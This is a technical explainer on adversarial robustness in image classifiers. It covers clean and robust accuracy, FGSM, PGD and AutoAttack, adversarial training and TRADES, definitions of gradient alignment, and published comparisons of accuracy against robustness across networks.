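# Clean accuracy, gradient alignment and adversarial robustness in trained neural networks

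## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the meanings of gradient alignment

Adversarial examples are inputs that have been slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies them. Usually the input is a photograph that a trained network labels correctly. An attacker shifts each pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the network then gives a different label, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep networks in 2013. They also found that one altered image often fools several networks, including ones with different designs and training data, so the effect is unlikely to be a quirk of a single model.

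Researchers therefore report two accuracies for a classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after an attacker has altered the inputs, within a stated limit, to try to change its answers. The two can differ greatly. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The network correctly labelled 91.6% of the 10,000 clean test pictures, but none of them once an attack could shift each pixel by a tenth of its range.

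Most attacks rely on the input gradient, the derivative of the model's loss with respect to each pixel. The size and steadiness of that gradient might therefore explain the gap between clean and robust accuracy. Investigating this requires careful definitions, partly because researchers use "gradient alignment" for at least five different quantities.

### The classifier, its loss and the attacker's budget

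A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers, and returns a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072: 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities p, and the cross-entropy loss measures how little probability the correct class y receives:

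L(θ, x, y) = −log p_y, where p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here θ stands for the network's weights. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the average loss on the training data small.

The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much an attacker can change an input. Most work on images uses the ℓ∞ norm, under which no single value may change by more than ε. Common settings are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The main alternative is the ℓ2 norm, which measures the Euclidean length of the whole change. A robust accuracy figure means little unless the budget is also given. One network that Durgule trained to resist changes of 0.1 was 73.0% accurate at that budget and 8.4% accurate at 0.2.

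Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example for a correctly classified input as any valid input within distance ε that the classifier assigns to another class. Correspondingly, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define a network as robust at x if its prediction is the same for every allowed change to x. This definition covers a whole region of inputs, but attacks test only a few points in it.

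### Attacks, and why their results are upper bounds

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes one step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The formula follows from treating the loss as linear near x. A change δ then raises the loss by the sum of δ_i times g_i over all pixels, where g is the input gradient. If each δ_i is limited to ±ε, the loss rises most when every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. The predicted rise is ε times ‖g‖₁, the sum of the gradient's absolute values.

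If the loss bends inside the budget, one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

The step size is α, and the projection Π keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid range. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and may restart several times. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do significantly better.

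Their results show how much measured robust accuracy depends on the attack. One CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, because anyone can check the misclassified input, but a failed attack may have missed such an input. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack can only lower it. Computing the true value directly is infeasible for large networks because finding the worst input in the budget is NP-hard.

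The bounds are also looser for some networks than for others, which can reverse a ranking. Qin and colleagues compared a network trained on PGD attacks with one trained under a penalty on non-linear loss. The PGD-trained network was more accurate under a weak attack (56.8% to 54.2%) but less accurate under their strongest attack (48.8% to 51.1%).

AutoAttack is the usual remedy. Croce and Hein assembled it from four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune it for each new defence:

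- APGD-CE is a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, each time resuming from the best point so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR is the same search with a different loss, run towards each of nine wrong classes.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong class, again with nine targets.
- Square Attack is a random search that reads only the network's scores and needs no gradient. It gets 5,000 queries per image.

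AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks breaks it. It uses a second loss because the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero when a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1. The attack then has no gradient to follow, which is one form of gradient masking. The DLR ("difference of logits ratio") loss divides the gap between two class scores by the spread among the top scores, so scaling up all the scores does not flatten the loss. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 79.7% under APGD-CE alone and 40.2% under the full set of attacks.

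Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components and found lower robust accuracy than published for all but one. For 13 networks, it was more than 10 percentage points lower. For a network from Mądry's group, it dropped only from 47.0% to 44.0%, so the conjecture about PGD was roughly right for that network but badly wrong for others.

AutoAttack's result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires proof that no adversarial example exists for a given input, which is feasible mainly for small problems. One network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has a verified lower bound of 93.32% and an AutoAttack upper bound of 93.96%. Most CIFAR-10 results in the literature have an upper bound but no useful lower bound.

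Robust accuracy also counts as failures the images that the network misclassifies without any attack. To correct for this, one can divide robust accuracy by clean accuracy. This gives the survival rate, which is the share of correctly classified clean inputs that stay correct under attack. For Mądry's network under twenty steps of PGD, it is 45.8/87.3, or about 52%.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

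min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. Each training step runs PGD on a batch of images against the current weights, then updates the weights using the gradient of the loss on the attacked images. Under Danskin's theorem, the weight gradient at the inner maximum gives a valid direction for reducing the outer objective. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

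With seven attack steps per update, the method needs roughly eight times the gradient computation of ordinary training, which is why so much work tries to use a single step instead. It also needs large networks; small ones trained against PGD sometimes predicted the same class for every input. The method also lowers clean accuracy. The architecture that scored 87.3% with it reaches 95.2% with ordinary training.

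Some versions of adversarial training use both clean and adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the clean loss and the loss on FGSM examples. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.25, this cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### How small changes add up: a linear example

Suppose a classifier has two classes, A and B, and predicts A when a single score, s = w·x + b, is positive. The input x has 3,072 values, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01.

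An attacker who wants to lower the score subtracts ε from each value with a positive weight and adds ε to each value with a negative one. Every value now contributes a drop of 0.01 × ε. With ε = 8/255 the total is

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

Before the attack, an image has a score of 0.9, which the logistic function converts to a 71% probability for class A. The attack changes each pixel value by at most about 3% of its range, but it lowers the score to about −0.06, so the classifier labels the image B.

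Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because changes with random signs mostly cancel. The typical shift is 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.017, which is some 55 times smaller than the shift from coordinated changes. The attacker's advantage comes entirely from this coordination, and it grows with the number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues put the coordinated shift at ε·m·n for n inputs with average weight size m. This is also why training on noisy images is a poor defence. In their MNIST experiments, a network trained with random changes of ±ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples.

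For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst-case change to an input. A logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error on images altered by FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly near ordinary inputs. That claim is much more contestable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on networks whose output is exactly linear within small regions, and found that an image and its FGSM counterpart lie in different regions, with more non-linearity along the FGSM direction than along random ones. This rules out exact linearity, but a function with many slight kinks can still be nearly linear, so the result doesn't establish how good the linear approximation is for any particular network.

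### Five quantities called gradient alignment

Nearly all the measures use the cosine between two vectors, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖). The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, use "gradient alignment" for the cosine between the input gradient at x and the input gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. They chose this measure because FGSM is guaranteed to find the best attack if the gradient is constant within the budget. They also report the cosine between the perturbations that FGSM and PGD produce, which is a more direct check on whether FGSM gives similar results to PGD, which requires more computation.

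Two recent variants choose the second point differently. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) averages over random neighbours within only 1/255, and gives values of 0.98 to 1.00 for robust networks, against 0.85 for a standard CIFAR-10 network and 0.64 for a standard ImageNet one. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, compare the gradients before and after the attack step. Their measure, PertAlign, adds almost no computation, because single-step adversarial training already computes both gradients. The radius and direction matter, since a gradient can be steady within 1/255 but change direction sharply well before 8/255.

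Durgule measures the cosine between gradients at successive steps of PGD. At the first step, it averaged 0.758 for one adversarially trained network and 0.198 for another, which was the more robust of the two. Comparing 0.198 with the 0.98 to 1.00 in *The Scissors Effect* would make the more robust network look fragile. The datasets, budgets and step sizes all differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

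A separate line of work compares the input gradients of two networks. Attackers without access to a target network's internals often build their attack on a substitute and hope that it transfers. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) showed that, for a nearly linear loss and an ℓ2 budget, the cosine between the two networks' input gradients equals the fraction of a white-box attack's effect on the target's loss that the transferred attack achieves. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) averages this cosine over many images, but cautions that robust networks have near-zero gradients at many pixels, which a cosine over the full gradient treats as active.

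Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, compare the gradient with the image. They use the gradient of the predicted class's score Ψ, whereas the other measures use the gradient of the loss. They do not divide by the image's length, so their measure can exceed 1. For a linear classifier without a bias term, it equals the ℓ2 distance from the image to the decision boundary. In the linear example above, with b = 0, it would be 0.9/0.554, or about 1.6. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) uses a newer, related measure that turns the image and gradient into maps of spatial structure and scores how well they match.

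| What the measure compares | Formula | What a high value indicates | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients at two points in the budget | cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η)), with η random or an attack step | The gradient keeps its direction near x | Andriushchenko and Flammarion; *The Scissors Effect*; Teymourian and colleagues |
| One-step and multi-step attack directions | cos(δ_FGSM, δ_PGD) | The cheap attack agrees with the stronger one | Andriushchenko and Flammarion |
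| Successive attack steps | cos(∇ₓL(xᵗ), ∇ₓL(xᵗ⁺¹)) | PGD travels in a steady direction | Durgule |
| Gradients of two networks, f and h | cos(∇ₓL_f(x), ∇ₓL_h(x)) | Attacks on one network tend to work on the other | Demontis and colleagues; *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* |
| The gradient and the image itself | ∣x·∇ₓΨ(x)∣ / ‖∇ₓΨ(x)‖ | The gradient resembles the picture | Etmann and colleagues |

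The term "local gradient alignment" is best kept for the cosine between gradients at an input and at a nearby point within the budget.

All five differ from the cosine used in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024), cos(∇θL_clean, ∇θL_adv), which compares the gradients of the clean and adversarial losses with respect to the weights. A low value means that reducing the two losses requires different weight updates. It does not directly measure how the loss changes as a pixel changes.

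### Local linearity, curvature and the size of the gradient

Local linearity asks how well the gradient at x predicts the loss elsewhere in the budget. Qin and colleagues measure the worst error of that prediction:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ∣L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x)∣

A perfectly linear loss has γ = 0. Unlike a cosine, γ is in units of loss. It is measured at the worst point, whereas local gradient alignment is usually averaged over random points. A network with a narrow spike in its loss could therefore have a large γ despite good average alignment.

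Curvature describes how fast the gradient changes as the input moves. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the Hessian H, contains this information, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along its principal directions. A small step of length α along v changes the gradient g by about αHv. From this Teymourian and colleagues derive an approximation for PertAlign:

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²

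The symbol ⊥ marks the part of Hv at right angles to the gradient. Misalignment depends on curvature relative to the size of the gradient. A network with a very small gradient can have poor alignment even where its loss is only mildly curved, because a small change to such a gradient can greatly alter its direction.

The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's size, so multiplying the loss by a positive constant leaves it unchanged. The linear classifier's input gradient always points along the same line, so its local gradient alignment is exactly 1, and FGSM and PGD produce the same attack. That attack still makes the classifier mislabel the image whose score is 0.9. If we shrink every weight from 0.01 to 0.001 and adjust b so that the image keeps its score, the alignment is still 1, but the attack can lower the score by only 0.096, which is too little to change the classification.

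## Splitting a difference in robust accuracy into parts

A network can have low robust accuracy because it mislabels many images to begin with, or because its correct labels are easy to overturn. Two identities separate these possibilities, and neither needs any assumption about the network, the data or the norm. The first rearranges the definition of the survival rate:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × survival rate

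This is just the rule for conditional probability.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use a sum instead:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Robust error is 1 minus robust accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the network labels correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so that some allowed change flips the label. Every input that fails under attack was either mislabeled from the start or labeled correctly and then flipped, so robust error is exactly the sum of clean error and boundary error. Boundary error also equals clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, so anyone with those two figures can compute both splits.

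When defining boundary error, it is easy to omit the condition that the network labels the input correctly. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) and *THAT* (2021) both define boundary error over all inputs near the boundary, including ones that the network already mislabels. Suppose a network mislabels 15 of 100 images and an attack can flip 35 of the other 85, so robust error is 50%. If 5 of the 15 mislabelled images also lie near the boundary, the looser definition counts them as both clean errors and boundary errors, giving a total of 55%.

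The identities can also fail for measured figures if the evaluator scores only the final attacked image and the attack pushes an image the network had misclassified into the right class. This effect is usually negligible, but Teymourian and colleagues describe networks, trained against a single-step attack, whose FGSM accuracy exceeds their clean accuracy. Their "survival rate" under FGSM would be above 100% and their boundary error would be negative.

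### How TRADES turns the sum into a training loss

Clean error and boundary error are both counts of mistakes. A tiny change to the weights usually leaves a count unchanged, so there is no useful gradient to train on. Zhang and colleagues therefore replace each count with a smooth loss. Their method, TRADES, in the form that most people use, is:

min over θ of the average of [ CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) ]

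CE is the cross-entropy loss on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the class probabilities at x′ differ from those at x. The weight β (1/λ in Zhang and colleagues' notation) sets how much the second term matters. Mądry's objective has no such weight because it compares the prediction on the attacked image directly with the true label. The TRADES penalty doesn't use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

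Each update begins by adding a little Gaussian noise to x, because the divergence has its minimum at x, where its gradient is zero and an attack couldn't start. PGD then searches for the x′ that most changes the prediction, using ten steps in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and the optimiser updates the weights on both terms together.

The theory behind this covers two classes, with labels Y = ±1 and a score f whose sign gives the prediction:

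R_rob(f) − R*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_φ(f) − R*_φ) + E[ max over X′ of φ(f(X′)·f(X)/λ) ]

Here R_rob is robust error and R*_nat is the lowest clean error any classifier could achieve. The surrogate loss φ could be the hinge or logistic loss, R_φ is its average on clean inputs, and R*_φ is the minimum of that average. The function ψ⁻¹ converts excess surrogate loss into excess error. The last term is never smaller than the boundary error, because φ is at least 1 whenever an allowed change crosses the boundary and makes f(X′)·f(X) zero or negative. If both terms on the right are small, robust error is guaranteed to be close to the lowest possible clean error.

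Zhang and colleagues also prove that no tighter bound of this form holds in general, because the two sides are nearly equal for some distributions and classifiers. To see how tight the bound is on real data, they trained networks to tell handwritten 1s from 3s and found that the two sides differed by 0.006 to 0.007. They call these differences very small, but the networks' robust error was itself only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the true value. With the same ratio on CIFAR-10, where robust error is near 50%, the bound would be near 100% and therefore useless.

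The multi-class version is also a heuristic extension of the theorem, and PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the training loss may be lower than the bound. The bound does not imply that reducing boundary error must increase clean error, despite the paper's title. *THAT* adds that with many classes, most of the KL term comes from classes with near-zero probability, which hardly affect the prediction.

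β is still an effective way to control the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with β from 0.1 to 5. As β increased, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%, while accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%. Boundary error therefore fell by about half, from 64.8% to 31.1%. Most of the benefit came at low values of β. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 increased robust accuracy by 11.2 points and reduced clean accuracy by 1.8 points, whereas raising it from 4 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 0.4 points and reduced clean accuracy by 1.2 points. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, the same range of β raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

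### The same gain, divided two ways

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran TRADES in *ExGrad* as a baseline for their method, which recombines clean and adversarial weight gradients. They trained a 28-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and three random seeds for each β. The boundary errors and survival rates below are calculated from their accuracies.

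| β | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy | Boundary error, PGD-20 | Survival, PGD-20 | AutoAttack accuracy | Survival, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84.94% | 50.23% | 34.71% | 59.1% | 47.51% | 55.9% |
| 6 | 84.21% | 52.33% | 31.88% | 62.1% | 49.53% | 58.8% |
| 9 | 82.40% | 53.12% | 29.28% | 64.5% | 49.88% | 60.5% |

Between β = 3 and β = 9, clean error rises by 2.54 points and boundary error falls by 5.43, so accuracy under PGD-20 (PGD with 20 steps) rises by 2.89 points. The fall in boundary error equals 188% of this net gain, and the rise in clean error offsets the extra 88%.

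The product identity gives different figures. If A is clean accuracy, S is the survival rate and bars mark the average of the two networks, then

change in robust accuracy = S̄ × (change in A) + Ā × (change in S)

This split is also exact. In this split, lower clean accuracy lowers robust accuracy by 1.57 points, and better survival raises it by 4.46. The reduction is smaller than the 2.54-point drop in clean accuracy because, on average, an attack would have broken about 38% of the lost images anyway.

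The gain in PGD-20 accuracy is much larger than the spread between seeds (standard deviations of 0.39 and 0.23 points). The drop in clean accuracy is less certain, because the standard deviation at β = 3 is 1.84 points. With three seeds, a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of nearly 7 points to a gain of nearly 2. Any error in clean accuracy affects both parts of the split, so the parts are much less certain than their total. The drop is probably real, since Zhang and colleagues saw clean accuracy fall steadily over a similar range of β with much less noise. Ye and colleagues evaluated each run at the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on the test set. This slightly inflates the PGD figures, and it may mean that they compared different values of β at different stages of training.

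In other cases the choice of identity reverses the conclusion. Xu and colleagues measured the errors of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 by class. Clean error was 34.8% on pictures of cats and 6.1% on pictures of cars. Robust error was 82.7% on cats and 34.3% on cars, a difference of 48.4 points. Under the sum identity, 28.7 of those points come from clean error and 19.7 from boundary error, which suggests that the main problem is recognising cats at all. But only 26.5% of correctly labelled cats survived the attack, against 70.0% of cars. Under the product identity, 13.8 points come from clean accuracy and 34.6 from survival, which suggests that the main problem is fragility.

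Both calculations are correct. They differ because boundary error cannot exceed clean accuracy, so a network that recognises few cats will have a small boundary error however fragile those correct predictions are. The survival rate is better for comparing how fragile correct predictions are. Neither measure should be used alone, since a classifier that gives every image the same label has a survival rate of 100% and a boundary error of zero.

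### Bias and variance

Clean error can itself be split further. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, asked why adversarially trained networks can fit their training images almost perfectly and still do badly on clean test images. They measured the squared difference between a network's class probabilities and the true label, averaged over test images and over networks trained on different data. This risk is the sum of two parts:

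- Bias is the squared difference between the true label and the average prediction of all those networks.
- Variance is how much the individual networks' predictions scatter around that average.

To estimate the two parts, Yu and colleagues split the training set in half, trained a network on each half and compared the two networks' predictions. They repeated this for training budgets from 0 to 20/255 on CIFAR-10, and up to 16/255 on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

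Bias rose steadily with the training budget and made up most of the risk. Variance rose, peaked near what they call the robust interpolation threshold, and then fell. This threshold is the smallest budget at which the network no longer fits the attacked training images, meaning that it misclassifies more than 2% of them. The pattern also appeared with ℓ2 budgets, with a cross-entropy version of the split, and when they stopped training at epoch 100.

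This counts against two simple explanations for the lost accuracy. One is that adversarial training only makes decision boundaries more complex, in which case variance should keep rising with the budget. The other is that it acts as ordinary regularisation, which makes a model simpler and steadier, so variance should only fall as the budget grows.

Yu and colleagues then used the pattern to test simplified models of adversarial training. Papers often illustrate it with a two-dimensional drawing in which each training point has a small box around it and the boundary must weave between the boxes. When Yu and colleagues trained networks on such data, variance only rose. The same construction in 20 dimensions produced the rise and fall seen on images. The test therefore rules out the two-dimensional drawing as a guide, but not jagged boundaries in high dimensions.

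Adding Gaussian noise to the training images once, before training, made both bias and variance rise throughout. Drawing fresh noise for every batch reproduced the full pattern, so the perturbations have to keep changing but don't have to be adversarial. Logistic regression also reproduced the pattern, apart from a small initial dip in bias, so it doesn't depend on a non-linear network.

If bias is the larger part, methods that only reduce variance can't help much. Early stopping reduced variance but slightly increased bias, and widening networks beyond a certain point barely reduced bias. Extra unlabelled images and adversarial pre-training both reduced bias.

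These results concern squared error on clean images, so they don't carry over directly to robust accuracy. Yu and colleagues also split the error on attacked test images into bias and variance. As the test attack grew stronger, bias went from rising with the training perturbation budget to falling with it. Variance also fell and stayed relatively small. Training on larger perturbations therefore makes the average prediction worse on clean images and better on strongly attacked ones.

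### What a split leaves open

A weak attack makes both splits inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues tested one TRADES network, with clean accuracy of 84.9%, under several attacks. Its boundary error was 28.3% under PGD-20, 23.5% under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest boundary, and 3.7% under their run of the Carlini–Wagner attack. An apparent improvement in survival may therefore only mean that the attack missed more of the network's failures.

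The parts also don't identify causes. In the TRADES runs, changing β changed both clean error and boundary error, so it makes no sense to ask which of them produced the gain. Gradient alignment doesn't appear in either identity. Estimating how much of a difference in robust accuracy it explains would take a regression across many networks, or an experiment that changes alignment and holds everything else fixed. No study seems to have made that estimate, though several come close.

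*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) uses gradient alignment as a predictor in a regression across 48 networks, but the outcome is how well an attacker can reconstruct private training images. The alignment score comes from work on gradients that resemble images. The regression had a pseudo-R², a rough measure of fit, of 0.244 on the networks used for fitting and 0.085 on the test networks. Adversarial robustness predicted this leakage much better.

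In the largest correlational study of this kind, *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10. Their outcome was the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. Their measures included the size of the input gradient but not local gradient alignment. Gradient size had a rank correlation of −0.42 with the gap, so networks with larger gradients tended to have smaller gaps. Among networks with similar loss under PGD, the correlation was −0.35, the strongest of all the measures they compared. However, the correlations varied greatly between training setups, so a share estimated by regression would depend heavily on which networks were included.

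Experiments have a different problem, because it is hard to change one property of the gradient alone. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compares ordinary training on ImageNet with adversarial training and with a direct penalty on gradient size. The penalty also reduced the error of a linear approximation to the loss by about two orders of magnitude, so any robustness gained could come from smaller gradients, steadier ones or both. *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (2020) comes closer to changing one property alone. It tests a penalty that targets alignment directly, and compares it with plain training and PGD training on six datasets. There, alignment means agreement between the gradient and a preferred direction in input space, not between gradients at neighbouring points. On one dataset the penalty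 also partly masked the gradients for one class, so PGD and an attack without gradient access gave different results.

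## How clean and robust accuracy vary together across published networks

Raising β in TRADES lowers a network's clean accuracy and raises its robust accuracy. Published networks differ in much more than β, so the more accurate of two networks isn't necessarily the less robust. Researchers who have compared published networks report positive correlations between clean accuracy and robustness, negative correlations, and no consistent correlation. Much of the disagreement comes from which networks they chose and how they measured robustness.

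### Networks trained without attacks

Robust accuracy at the usual budgets is no use for ranking ordinary networks, because a strong attack makes them misclassify nearly every image and they all score close to zero. Researchers instead look for the smallest perturbation that changes a network's label for each image, and average its size over many images. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images that the network labels correctly and whose smallest perturbation is larger than ε.

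Two networks with the same average perturbation size can have different survival rates at a given budget. Suppose one network's smallest adversarial perturbation is 3/255 on every image, while another's is 1/255 on 90% of images and 21/255 on the rest. Both average 3/255, but at a budget of 8/255 the first has a survival rate of zero and the second 10%. Like measured robust accuracy, the measured perturbation size is an upper bound on the true value.

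An early study, *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016), found that more accurate networks generally took larger perturbations to fool. It tested eight ImageNet networks, with error rates from 43.2% for AlexNet to 25.1% for ResNet-152, on 10,000 training images that all eight classified correctly. On one photograph of a tiger shark, the attack had to change some pixels by 9 brightness levels out of 255 to fool ResNet-152, but by only 1 to fool VGG-16, an older and less accurate network.

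The attacks are the weak point because each one moves in a straight line along the gradient computed at the original image until the label changes. Such an attack can miss a much closer decision boundary and make the network look more robust than it is.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, used stronger attacks and came to the opposite conclusion. They tested 18 ImageNet networks on up to 1,000 validation images, leaving out those that a network already misclassified. Their attacks took many steps towards a randomly chosen wrong class and succeeded almost every time, and a binary search then looked for the smallest perturbation that worked. AlexNet, the second least accurate network, was the most robust. For the ℓ∞ norm, they fitted this relationship:

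smallest perturbation ≈ 0.029 × ln(1 − clean accuracy) + 0.062

With pixel values from 0 to 1, the formula gives a perturbation of about 0.038 for AlexNet (56.9% accurate) and 0.011 for NASNet (82.7% accurate). In this formula, halving the error rate lowers the perturbation by 0.02.

However, Su and colleagues fitted the line to only six of the 18 networks, the ones on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that no other network beat them on both accuracy and robustness. Along any such frontier, robustness must fall as accuracy rises, because otherwise one network would beat another on both. The selection therefore makes the line's slope negative, and only its steepness is informative. The other networks fit the trade-off less well. One small MobileNet was only 59.1% accurate and also among the easiest to attack. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks were generally more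 accurate and also slightly more robust in the ℓ∞ norm.

The formula also fails when extrapolated to higher clean accuracies. The perturbation size it gives reaches zero at a clean accuracy of about 88% and is negative above that, yet standard networks have since passed 90%.

More recent results, however, again link higher clean accuracy to greater robustness. *Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested 283 networks on 1,000 ImageNet images and found a rank correlation of 0.70 between clean accuracy and the average ℓ2 size of the smallest successful perturbation, which it calls perturbation tolerance. The most accurate network, a very large vision transformer at 89.6%, had roughly the same tolerance as ResNet-50s trained adversarially for the study and was about 22 percentage points more accurate.

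I would put limited weight on the size of that correlation.

The attack took only three gradient steps, so it overestimates the smallest perturbation, possibly more for some designs than for others. The ℓ2 norm also makes networks that take larger images look more robust, because the same change per pixel has a norm 1.5 times as large on a 336-by-336 image as on a 224-by-224 one. The ℓ∞ norm doesn't have this problem, and with it the correlation was 0.72. A more serious problem is that the sample mixes convolutional networks with vision transformers, which were much more tolerant of perturbations as a group. The correlation may partly reflect differences in architecture and in the amount of training data.

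Linsley and colleagues also compared the location of each perturbation with a map of the parts of the picture that people find useful for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. The match between the two is called "adversarial alignment" and, unlike local gradient alignment, it depends on data from people. It took larger perturbations to fool the more accurate networks, but their adversarial alignment was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and alignment.

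The same group (Feng, Linsley and colleagues) presented a later version, *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, at an ICLR 2025 workshop. They again found that tolerance rises with ImageNet accuracy while alignment with human vision falls. Adversarial training and "harmonization" each improved both tolerance and alignment. Harmonization, which adds a loss term that pushes the network's gradients towards the human maps, did so with little or no loss of ImageNet accuracy, whereas adversarial training reduced it. In the 2023 experiments, a harmonized ResNet-50 was 14% more accurate than an adversarially trained one but had a lower average tolerance (14.7 against 24.0). *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) concludes that different forms of alignment with human vision play distinct roles in robustness.

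In smaller networks the correlation has no reliable sign. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, studied the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary, which is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. In networks of up to 12 layers, larger distances went with better test accuracy in some settings and not in others. A modified distance that accounts for how the data vary generally predicted test accuracy better. This makes sense if test accuracy depends on variations that occur in real images, while an attack can use any direction.

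### What robust networks give up in clean accuracy

For adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy is well above zero and researchers can use it directly. RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, tests submitted networks with AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks designed against a particular defence, so each entry shows the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. It doesn't list the clean accuracy an ordinary network would have reached.

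Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, added that comparison in July 2026 for 186 robust networks, across four combinations of dataset and budget. He used several baselines:

- The best, the median and the median of the top ten standard networks on the Papers with Code leaderboards, with and without networks that used extra training data.
- The best standard network published by the end of the robust network's own year.
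- A standard network with the same architecture, or a similar one where no figure for the same architecture existed.

The gaps below are averages in percentage points, and negative numbers mean that the robust networks are less accurate on clean images.

| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best standard network | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
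|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 (10 networks) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 (30 networks) |

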